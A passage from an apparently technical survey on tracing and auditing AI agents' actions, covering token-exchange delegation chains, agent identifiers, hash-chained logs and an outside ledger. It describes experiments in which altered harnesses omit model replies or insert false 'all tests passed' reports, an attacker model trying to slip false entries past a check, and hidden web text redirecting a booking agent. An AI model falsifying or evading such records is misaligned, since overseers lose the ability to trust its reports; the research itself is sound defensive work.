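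These products show that large platforms can work without static keys, which is the part of AIMS that many companies already practice for other software. Lombardo presents them as confirmation that AIMS is the right approach. But they do not show that anyone keeps the audit records described in Section 11, because a platform can accept a short-lived credential and log very little about its use.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, HashiCorp took a similar step when it added built-in support for SPIFFE to version 1.21 of Vault, a product that stores and issues credentials. They conclude that products for agent identity still use incompatible credential formats and delegation rules, and that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. An auditor who follows an action from one company's product to another's may therefore find the same agent under different names in the two logs.

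*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic engineer, adapts AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform gives each agent an identifier that it never reassigns, and signs the statement that the agent exchanges for an access token. If the company deleted its invoice agent and created a new one with the same name, old log entries would still point to the old agent. The identifier reveals nothing about the agent, so an auditor would need the platform's own list to identify the agent.

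Workload Identity Security Events, a format drafted by Lombardo and others, may also improve revocation records. It would let systems notify one another when a credential changes, when an issuer stops trusting a workload or when a process no longer passes its checks. If the recipients stored these notices, an auditor could establish when each service was notified of a change in an agent's access.

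### Actions that leave no credential record

A credential system can record an action only if the action requires a credential. The purchasing agent in the earlier worked example took 20 actions. If it had obtained one token for its 6 database queries and another for its 4 emails, the authorization server would have two entries, and the database and mail gateway could record those 10 actions between them. If the 8 files were on the agent's own disk, it could read them without presenting a token. The helper program's 2 uploads went to an outside site for which the company's authorization server had issued no credential.

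The entries that do exist may show only that the agent had permission. The company lets its invoice agent update supplier records because suppliers sometimes change banks. The database would show an authenticated agent, a valid token and an allowed request whether the change at 02:14 was legitimate or the result of a forged invoice. The evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in the invoice and the harness log.

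*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that systems should check permission each time an agent calls a tool, because an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. Such a check is a form of the complete mediation described earlier, and it could also record every call that passed through it.

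Even a check on every call can miss harm that builds up over many calls. The invoice agent might be allowed to read any supplier's record, but reading all 5,000 in one night would amount to copying the database. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems. The records could still help, because an auditor can count 5,000 reads under one identifier if the database logs them all.

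Stolen credentials cause a different problem, because actions are then recorded under the wrong identity. Some credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If an attacker copies the invoice agent's bearer token, the database will log the attacker's requests as the agent's. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. A stronger defense is to require whoever presents a token to prove they hold a private key, since a stolen token is useless without the key. Special hardware can make the key hard to copy.

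An attacker who runs code inside the agent's process may not need to copy the key, because the process can use it on request. Every log outside the machine would then show a genuine certificate and token. The company might find the intrusion in the operating system's record of what the process ran, or by noticing database requests that match no tool call in the harness log.

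## Tracing an action to the agent and the person behind it

The invoice agent acted in its own name, so the company only had to work out which copy made the change. An agent that works for a person uses that person's authority and may pass some of it to another agent. Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant agent to book a cheap flight. The assistant hands the task to a booking agent, which buys a ticket from an airline. The airline has the best record of the purchase, but that record may omit the employee or either agent.

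### An agent in a person's session

When the employee signs in to the airline's website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser sends with every later request so the site can look up her account. If an agent controls her browser or has a copy of the cookie, its requests include the same string, and the site logs them under her name. When the agent runs in her own browser, even the network address and browser version match hers. An SC Media opinion column describes the same problem at companies that put agents through login steps designed for people, where the resulting log entries are "indistinguishable from human sessions".

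Engineers call this impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes it from delegation. Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, whereas under delegation the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the user. The standard allows both, so impersonation doesn't require a copied cookie; an authorization server can issue a valid token that names only the employee.

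### Token exchange from user to airline

In a token exchange, an agent trades one token for another at the authorization server. It sends a subject token, which represents the person it acts for, and may also send an actor token, which represents the agent itself. If the server issues a delegation token, the `sub` field names the person and the `act` field names the agent. In the flight example, assuming that the airline accepts tokens from the company's server, the exchange could work like this:

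1. The employee signs in and allows the assistant to act for her. The server issues token A, which lists the assistant as a permitted actor.
2. The assistant sends the server token A and its own token. It gets back token B, which it uses to call the booking agent.
3. The booking agent sends the server token B and its own token. It gets back token C, which it presents to the airline.

| Field | Token A | Token B | Token C |
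|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient (`aud`) | Authorization server | Booking agent | Airline |
| Person (`sub`) | Employee | Employee | Employee |
| Current actor (`act`) | None | Assistant | Booking agent |
| Earlier actor (nested `act`) | None | None | Assistant |
| Permission (`scope`) | Search and book flights | Search and book flights | Book flights |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:10 |

The server builds the chain by placing the earlier actor inside the current one. The identity fields of token C would look like this:

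```
"sub": "employee@company.example",
"act": {
  "sub": "booking-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The airline can log all three names, the permission, and its own facts about the sale, such as the fare and the time. It can't log that the employee asked for a cheap flight, because no token contains her request. Token C also doesn't show what the assistant was allowed to do, because an `act` field holds only facts about identity. To find that out, an auditor would have to look up token B in the authorization server's log.

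Jones and colleagues make earlier actors "informational only", so the airline may record the assistant's name but must not use it to decide whether to accept the request. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, is stricter and requires systems to validate the whole chain and ensure that no step passes on more permission than the delegator had.

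A token exchange also doesn't tie the new token's validity to the old one's, so if the server cancels token A at 10:05, token C may still work until 10:10.

### What a skipped exchange hides

The chain is accurate only if every agent completes its step. The booking agent might skip step 3 and forward token B to the airline. The airline should refuse it, because token B is meant for the booking agent. But the purchase can still go through if token B also lists the airline as a recipient, or if the airline doesn't check. The airline then logs the assistant as the buyer and omits the booking agent, which chose the fare. The authorization server has no record of a third step.

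| What happens | Agents in the airline's log |
|---|---|
| Both agents include their own tokens | Booking agent, with the assistant as earlier actor |
| The assistant leaves out its own token in step 2 | Booking agent only |
| The booking agent forwards token B | Assistant only |
| The booking agent uses the employee's session cookie | None |

All four entries identify the employee, and none shows that anything is missing. An entry that lists the booking agent as the only agent looks the same as one made when the employee uses that agent directly.

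The standard does little to prevent this, because it lets the authorization server decide whether a token names the actor at all. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that it also lacks common rules for preserving or validating a chain over several exchanges, and they propose some in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token, or to classify what type of entity it is. Without such a classification, an auditor who sees the name "booking-agent" may have to guess whether it belongs to an AI agent or an ordinary program.

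Otsuka and colleagues report that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the login standard OpenID Connect, has proposed "on-behalf-of" flows to deal with impersonation. They doubt that these flows will scale, because the flows ask a person for consent through a separate channel and agents work much faster than people can answer. In their view, the central accountability gap is that no deployed standard can verify a chain with several steps.

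### Permission signed by the user

In the flight example, the airline relies on the authorization server for evidence that the employee agreed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user also sign the permission. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect and uses three tokens.

| Token | Contents | What a valid token shows |
|---|---|---|
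| User ID token | Facts about the user, signed by the login provider | The provider authenticated this user |
| Agent ID token | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its capabilities and limits | These facts belong to this agent |
| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permissions and the expiry time, signed by the user | The user's key authorized this agent to do these things |

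The user signs in, registers the agent with the login provider and signs a delegation token. A service that receives this token, along with the tokens identifying the user and the agent, can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person permitted. The delegation token can refer to the other two by their hashes, so an attacker can't attach the user's permission to a different agent. It can also include an address where the service should send records of what the agent does.

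The agent ID token can prevent mistakes as well as help explain them. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. Its diagnosis carries a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed its text-only limit, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

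South and colleagues want the signature to ensure that the user "knowingly" granted the permission, but a signature shows only that someone used the user's key. Most people would probably let their software manage the key, and it might sign after a single click. South and colleagues also warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests approve them without reading.

The paper suggests letting users write permissions in ordinary language. A model converts the text into exact rules about files and services, and the user reviews them. In the paper's example, a user gives an agent access to the "projectAlpha" folders but no financial folders. If the model failed to recognize a folder called "Q3 forecast" as financial and the user didn't notice, the records would show valid permission to read it. An auditor could find the mistake only by comparing the rules with the user's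 original text, so the operator has to keep both.

### Identifiers for outsiders

A person who gets a phone call from an unknown agent has no token to inspect. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers that such outsiders could use. Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. It contains a unique identifier and attributes, which are any other facts that might help the recipient. The paper tentatively suggests starting with three:

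- a system card, which documents the AI system
- a database of past incidents that involved the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created

An API key usually identifies a user or device to one service. If a faulty agent spams several discussion forums, each forum can cancel the agent's key, but none can tell that the same agent is disrupting the others. If the agent had the same ID on every forum, they could all report it to its deployer, the company that runs it, which could shut it down.

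Chan and colleagues also describe an investigation into scam calls. A user tells an agent to create several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and have them call victims. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call. After victims complain, the police use the IDs to find the deployers, then follow the links to the original agent and its user. The police might have reached the same user by tracing network addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time in this case.

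A scammer could avoid the IDs fairly easily. Users can run agents without IDs on their own machines, or copy text by hand into a new session so that the deployer records no link to the old one. The telephone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs, but then honest people who run their own agents would need a simple way to get IDs for them.

The recipient also has to know that an ID is genuine. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge a new one, or attach someone else's real ID to a different agent. An encrypted connection protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. Preventing the misuse of a real ID requires a cryptographic link between the ID and each output of the agent. If these protections fail, the records could implicate an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues say an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. They recommend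 limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

### Trails split between organizations

A flight booking is harder to investigate if a separate travel agency runs the booking agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The fault could lie with the user's agent, the agency's or the airline's, and each organization has only part of the audit trail.

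Their draft proposes that each party record its own part, using four types of record:

| Type | Possible entry for the flight |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The employee asked for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | The assistant allowed the agency's agent to book an economy seat |
| Authorization transition | The employee approved the payment |
| Action | The airline issued a business-class ticket |

Every record includes a trace identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to the recorded event. An auditor could start from the ticket and follow the references back to the point where the request changed from economy to business class. If economy is listed in the delegation record but business class is listed in the agency's request to the airline, the change happened at the agency. The airline records the request it received rather than the agent's account of it, so its entry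 is independent evidence of what the agency's agent asked for.

Matching the records by time requires the clocks to agree. Suppose the employee cancels her permission at 10:05:00 and the airline's log shows the purchase at 10:04:30. The purchase appears to come first, but if the airline's clock is a minute slow, the purchase happened at 10:05:30, after she had cancelled. When one event leads to another, a reference between them can establish their order without clocks. Here neither event led to the other, so the companies would have to synchronize their clocks or record how far apart they are.

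The identifiers also have to be passed along at every step. In comments on the draft, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. That step has no OAuth token to carry the identifiers, so the parties would need another way to pass them on.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude. A company's power to demand records depends on its relationship with the other side. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents run by one organization, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, which has no central authority. A company could require its travel agency to keep matching records by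 contract, but it has no such power over a website that its agent happens to visit.

The auditing draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on the work, which the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. She and Birkholz published a revised draft in September.

### How many organizations can trace their agents

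Many organizations have trouble tracing agents even in their own systems. The Cloud Security Alliance article *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (24 February 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Strata, an identity-software company. Only 28 percent of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments. Another 46 percent said they could in some environments, 9 percent said they could not in any, and 16 percent were unsure.

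The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the dates of the survey, so it is hard to tell how precise or representative these figures are. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, since it sells the kind of product the article recommends investing in. On the other hand, respondents rated their own organizations, and nobody seems to have checked whether they could trace an action when asked. The question also counts tracing an action to a system, which might identify a service account but not the person behind it. The share that could trace every action to a person may therefore be lower than 28 percent.

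### What a perfect chain leaves open

Even if every token and record in the flight example is correct, the chain shows only who permitted the purchase and which agent made it. If hidden text on a web page led the booking agent to choose business class, every step in the chain would still be valid. As with the forged invoice, an auditor would have to look for the cause in the harness log.

The chain also doesn't show what the employee understood. Token C permits the booking agent to book flights, but she may have thought she was approving a search. A copy of the approval screen would show whether it included the price and fare class, but not whether she read them. An agent that controls her browser might also have clicked the approval button itself, as with the email approvals discussed earlier.

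Knowing everyone in the chain may not settle who should pay, either. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Better identity records still help by narrowing an investigator's search. With the full chain, the company has to search the logs of two agents for the cause, whereas if it had only the employee's name, it might have to search the logs of every agent that could have used her account.

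### Identifiers that make people traceable

An identifier that lets an investigator follow an agent also lets others follow the person who uses it. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. A personal agent that keeps the same ID for years could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, even if the ID doesn't include a name. Attackers could steal the deployer's list of which ID belongs to which user, or a government could demand it. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the records passed between companies can reveal how large a task is and who took part in it. An airline, for example, needs a passenger's name but not the details of which agents her employer uses.

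There are several ways to limit what an identifier reveals:

- **A different identifier for each service.** The airline and a hotel then can't compare logs to find out that they dealt with the same agent.
- **An opaque reference at the company's boundary.** The airline's log identifies the company and a reference number, and only the company can connect that number to the employee and her agents.
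- **Selective disclosure.** South and colleagues suggest signed credentials from which a user or agent reveals only the facts that a service needs. An agent might prove that it can spend up to 500 euros without revealing who approved the limit.
- **Encryption for the auditor.** The service stores the identifier that links the records but can't read it.

The IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), an early draft, likewise tries to connect an agent's actions to a responsible human without a global identifier. It is a conceptual model and doesn't define a protocol.

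These measures make some kinds of tracing harder. If the faulty agent in the earlier example had a different identifier on each forum, the forums could no longer tell that they were reporting the same agent. The deployer could still connect the reports if it had kept a list of the identifiers it assigned. Similarly, the company needs a list to trace the opaque reference in the airline's log. If the company deletes its list after 30 days and the airline asks about the ticket on day 40, the airline can trace the purchase to the company but not to an agent or a person.

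## Tamper-evident logs and independent second records

The company in the flight example can trace the ticket only if nobody has altered its list of reference numbers. The staff who maintain the list could change it, and so could an intruder on the machine that stores it. Similarly, an agent's operator usually holds the log of the agent's actions and may want to edit it after something goes wrong. Cryptography can expose such edits, but it can't show that the log was complete or accurate when the system wrote it. To check that, an auditor needs a second record to compare with the first.

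### A hash chain on three entries

A hash function turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an agent's log contains three emails. The hashes in this example are invented and only four characters long.

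| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, email to supplier | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:15, email to newspaper | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 10:40, email to supplier | b94a | 20df |

Someone then changes "newspaper" to "supplier" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash gets e35b, which doesn't match the stored b94a. If the person who made the change also replaced the stored hash with e35b, the mismatch would move to entry 3, which still has b94a as its previous hash. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain at entry 3.

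A more careful editor would recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards. Anyone can run the hash function, and recalculating takes very little time even for a long log. The new chain would be consistent, so the auditor could detect the change only by knowing that the last hash used to be 20df. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own.

### Signatures and checkpoints

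The system that writes the log can sign each hash with a private key. An intruder who can edit the file but can't use the key can't produce valid signatures for the new hashes. But the operator, and often the harness, can use the key, so signatures don't stop either from rewriting the log.

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash, held by another party. If the operator sent 20df to an outside auditor at 11:00, any later change to the three entries would produce a final hash that differs from the auditor's copy. A checkpoint protects only the entries written before it, so an operator who sends one every hour still has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries.

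| Change | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With a later checkpoint elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder edits entry 2 only | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Intruder edits entry 2 and recalculates the hashes | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Key holder rewrites the log from entry 2 | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Anyone deletes entry 3 | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Harness never writes an entry | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
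| Harness writes a false entry | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

An intruder may also take over the machine that holds the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and prevents the attacker from reading entries written before the takeover, or from changing or destroying them undetected. To make such changes detectable, the machine can derive a new key after every entry and erase the old one, so an attacker who takes over at noon can't find the keys for the morning's entries. The method doesn't protect entries written after the attacker takes control.

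In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the logging system itself may be dishonest. Clients send it events to store, and auditors repeatedly challenge it to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with the one they saw before.

With a simple chain, connecting an old entry to the latest hash means recalculating every hash in between. Crosby and Wallach make the proof much shorter by arranging the hashes in a tree. The number of hashes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so proving that an event is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes. In their benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits per second.

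Their guarantee covers events logged before the logger became dishonest, and Crosby and Wallach assume the clients are honest. The assumption about clients is a problem for agents, because the client that reports the events is usually the harness.

### An outside custodian for agent records

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) combines chains, signatures and outside custody in a design for agents. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF architecture in which one party signs statements and a separate service registers them. The profile is an individual draft from April 2026, not a standard, and expires on 15 October 2026.

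The draft requires one record for every material action. Material actions include those that transfer money, create or change a contract, touch regulated data, make a decision that seriously affects someone, or commit another system to something hard to undo. The agent's operator writes and signs each record. An outside organization, the evidence custodian, then adds it to a list from which nobody may delete anything, and returns a signed receipt. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior. Under the draft, the guarantees are void if one company is both operator and custodian.

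The operator first calculates a hash of the record's contents, $c_n = \text{SHA-256}(\text{contents}_n)$. The chain hash for record $n$ is then

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(c_n \,\|\, h_{n-1} \,\|\, t_n \,\|\, a)$$

Here $\|$ means joining the values end to end, $t_n$ is the time of the action in milliseconds and $a$ is the agent's identifier. The first record uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous hash. The time and identifier are part of the calculation, so an auditor can check which agent a record belongs to and when the operator says it acted, without access to the record's contents.

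To check a record, the auditor needs the record itself, the previous chain hash and the operator's public key:

1. Recalculate the hash of the contents.
2. Recalculate the chain hash.
3. Verify the signature.
4. Check that the record's sequence number is exactly one higher than the previous record's.

The custodian also rejects any record whose claimed capture time is more than 300 seconds before its submission. This makes it hard to invent a record weeks later and pass it off as one made at the time. But the draft sets no limit on the delay between an action and its capture, so an operator could still submit a newly captured record of an old action.

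Each agent identifier has its own chain, and each record depends on the one before it. If the eight copies of the invoice agent shared an identifier, they would have to write their records one at a time. Separate identifiers would avoid the wait, but the auditor would have eight chains to check.

### Deleted entries and entries never written

Sequence numbers reveal a deleted record here, as they do in a gateway's log, because an auditor who sees record 43 follow record 41 knows that 42 is missing. But if the harness never recorded an email, the next recorded action takes the number the email would have had, and the sequence has no gap.

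The draft's security section is therefore too optimistic about detecting suppressed records. Emirdag considers an attacker who controls the capture software and suppresses records before anyone signs them, and argues that a gap in the numbers or an odd time would still be evidence of suppression. But a gap appears only if the action already had a number. Under the draft, either the operator's software numbers the records as it produces them, or the custodian numbers them on arrival. An attacker who drops the action before that point leaves no gap, and the times of the remaining records need not look odd. Emirdag does acknowledge that the operator and custodian could suppress or invent records together, and calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system".

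In Corollary 3, Zhao proves that no amount of protection for the harness log solves this problem. Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits cannot justify the verdict "supported" if, as in the coverage corollary, an extra violating action could always take place without changing the independent records that a decision rule uses.

The proof uses that corollary's two histories, which differ only in a violation that the audited party left out of its log. The submitted entries are the same in both, so their hashes, signatures and checkpoints are also identical, and all of them verify. By the same-records lemma, a sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

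The outside party holding the checkpoint stored a hash of whatever entries it received and calculated nothing about the agent's actions. An auditor can mistake the checkpoint for an independent record because an outsider holds it.

### Harnesses that write their own records

Dai and colleagues tested these limits on working software. They first examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None of them kept such a record. Thirteen had nothing like it, and the other three had only an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. One of those logs had a checksum, but the framework calculated that too.

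Language models read the code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company also found no such record in any framework and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen ratings. People rechecked a sample of the ratings in the wider study, but that sample included none for this property. The finding doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code, which the researchers excluded because they couldn't inspect the source.

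To test a hash chain, the researchers added one to the record of aider, a coding harness, and altered the harness to falsify the record while it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent produced incomplete records even without tampering. In the 28 runs with GPT-5.5 described earlier, 19 records lacked tool calls. The model sent 412 calls in total, and the saved records included 91 percent of them, omitting 37. Replies with several calls at once accounted for 21 of the missing calls, and invalid arguments accounted for 14. The researchers could not explain the other two.

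SWE-agent's records were misleading more often with some models than with others. Misleading gaps or labels appeared in 4 of 28 records with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is 15 rather than 19 because this count used stricter thresholds. An operator who checks a harness's log with one model should check it again after switching to another. The problem was rare in the other four harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from all five, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

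### Whether a careful reader can spot the changes

An auditor may not be able to detect an altered record by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues took 115 records of coding runs and, in a copy of each, removed an entry, rewrote one (for example, to turn a failed test into a pass) or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a model given both versions side by side could not reliably tell which was altered.

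Three language models then judged individual records without knowing which were altered. Twenty people did the same. Three of them judged each record, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged | Removals flagged | Rewrites flagged | Additions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
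| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Every reader did better than chance overall, but DeepSeek flagged records with a missing entry almost as rarely as it flagged clean ones. Gemini found the most alterations partly because it flagged so many records. If 10 records in 1,000 had been altered, Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of them along with about 413 clean ones. Claude would flag about 5 of the 10 and 52 clean ones. Neither would be much use for screening every run, but an investigator with a few suspect runs could use the results to decide which to examine first.

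The researchers also gave two of the models, Claude and DeepSeek, the records from the altered aider harness and asked whether each was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest records. It flagged all 14 records that contained the invented paragraph, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report every time. DeepSeek called 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, along with 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 with the invented paragraph, so its answers did not help to identify either kind of false record.

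The models were much better at understanding the runs. Given the record, Claude correctly named the fault the agent was trying to fix in 91 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent when given only the finished code. A reader can apparently learn a lot from a record without being able to tell whether it is accurate.

The models also overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. For each passage they quoted, they had to say whether it rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. Claude said 87 percent of its passages did, but the true figure was 69 percent. For Gemini the figures were 96 and 41 percent, and for DeepSeek 94 and 48 percent. Even the true figures are generous, because they count tool output that the harness had copied into its own record. An auditor who uses a model to review logs should therefore use a program to identify who wrote each piece of evidence.

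### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues then kept a second record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. A proxy copied every request the harness sent to the model and every reply. Other software recorded each process that started and each file that changed. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry.

A program compares the two records in both directions. It searches the harness's record for each message or tool call in the ledger, which reveals omissions. It then searches the ledger for each entry in the harness's record, which reveals additions and rewrites. Financial auditors perform the same two tests, called completeness and occurrence, but on a sample instead of every entry. In the aider runs with the invented paragraph, the ledger contained the model's real reply and nothing after it, so the paragraph had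 no match.

Each record format needs a short rule for dividing it into entries, and it may need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately adds, such as a notice that an action did not run. The check flags honest records if the exemptions are too narrow, and lets false entries pass as harness text if they are too broad. The researchers based the exemptions on an entry's position and structure because a dishonest harness could copy any exempted wording.

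| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged for false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aider altered to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records in five formats, from runs with DeepSeek | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate remains uncertain after the second test. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The researchers added more exemptions after reading some of these records, and the number fell to one. Most of the 37 were flagged for the same harmless reason: they contained a final tool output that the harness did not need to send back to the model.

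For the third test, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check reported all 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions, and flagged none of the 84 clean records for a false entry. It correctly reported omissions in 15 of those 84, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The check also flagged every record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a run on a different task, which shows that the rules were not too loose to find anything.

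In the last test, five of the 52 alterations count only because the researchers corrected a script that could not properly read one harness's database. They decided on the correction after they had the result.

They also tested the check against an attacker, a language model that was given the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents. It tried to add one false entry to each of 100 records over two rounds. All 65 attempts to add new text failed. The other 35 repeated something the model had said earlier in the run, and all of them passed because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the text.

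If an agent's tests passed in the morning and failed in the afternoon, a dishonest harness could paste the morning's report at the end of the record. After the first round, the researchers changed the rule so that each piece of text from the model could match only once. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

### What the ledger can't establish

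The ledger is evidence only if nothing bypasses it and nobody alters it. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy and could not write to the ledger's record of model traffic. None of the 84 runs made an outside connection. This setup provides complete mediation for model calls, which is easier to achieve for a coding agent in a sandbox than for one that uses a person's browser.

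Dai and colleagues assume that the ledger's operator is honest. To check the operator, they retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the three-harness test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. With two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An operator who has opted out of data retention may have no provider copies to compare.

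Model traffic alone is also poor evidence if the harness gives the model false information. The researchers altered one harness to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger. The ledger therefore recorded the false result as part of the next request to the model. But its separate record of processes showed that the test program had ended with an error. A check based on the process record flagged all 11 runs in which the harness had changed a result, and none of 14 normal runs.

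One of the two rewrites or omissions missed in the GPT-5.5 test fell in a known blind spot of the ledger. The harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger has only the exit code of the program that produced it. The check also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because no second system records how the harness composed them. It could therefore miss a false instruction that the harness attributes to the user.

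One research team ran all the tests, which covered fourteen coding tasks and five harnesses, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. A coding agent does most of its work in local files and processes, which the ledger records directly. For an agent that sends email, the ledger would contain the proposed message and the mail tool's reply, but a harness could fake the reply. The company would need the mail gateway's log to find out whether the message was delivered.

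The overhead was modest. The proxy added a median delay of about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step and the ledger kept each version. The researchers estimate that the ledger would need only 1.1 times as much space as the records if stored differently.

### Reconciling two logs

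Reconciliation means matching the entries in two logs and explaining whatever is left over. It is the routine form of the comparison that Dai and colleagues automated. For email, an auditor would choose a period, pair the harness and gateway entries by their shared identifier, and compare the recipient and attachment in each pair. Entries without a match need different explanations:

| Where the email appears | Possible explanations |
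|---|---|
| Gateway log only | The harness omitted it, the agent used another route to the gateway, or a person used the account |
| Harness log only | The harness invented it, the mail tool failed, the message went out by another route, or the gateway lost its entry |
| Both logs, with different details | One system recorded it wrongly, or something changed the message on the way |

Some unmatched entries are harmless. For example, an email sent at 23:59 may reach the gateway after midnight and appear in the gateway's log for the next day, so the auditor should check the entries just before and after midnight before reporting a gap.

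Under the guidance Zhao recommends, each deployment would name a second system to record each class of important action and would routinely reconcile the two records. The second record should keep only the fields needed for the decision. Unless every relevant action has to pass through at least one of the two systems, some actions may bypass both and appear in neither log.

### Estimating what both logs missed

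Two incomplete logs can give a rough estimate of how many actions are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose a harness log lists 80 commands an agent ran, an operating-system monitor lists 75, and 60 commands appear in both. Together the logs contain 80 + 75 − 60 = 95 different commands.

The harness log has 60 of the monitor's 75 commands, or 80 percent. If that is also its share of all the commands, then its 80 entries are 80 percent of the total:

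$$\hat N = \frac{80 \times 75}{60} = 100$$

The estimate is therefore 100 commands, 5 of them in neither log. With counts this small, chance alone could put the number of missing commands anywhere from none to about eleven.

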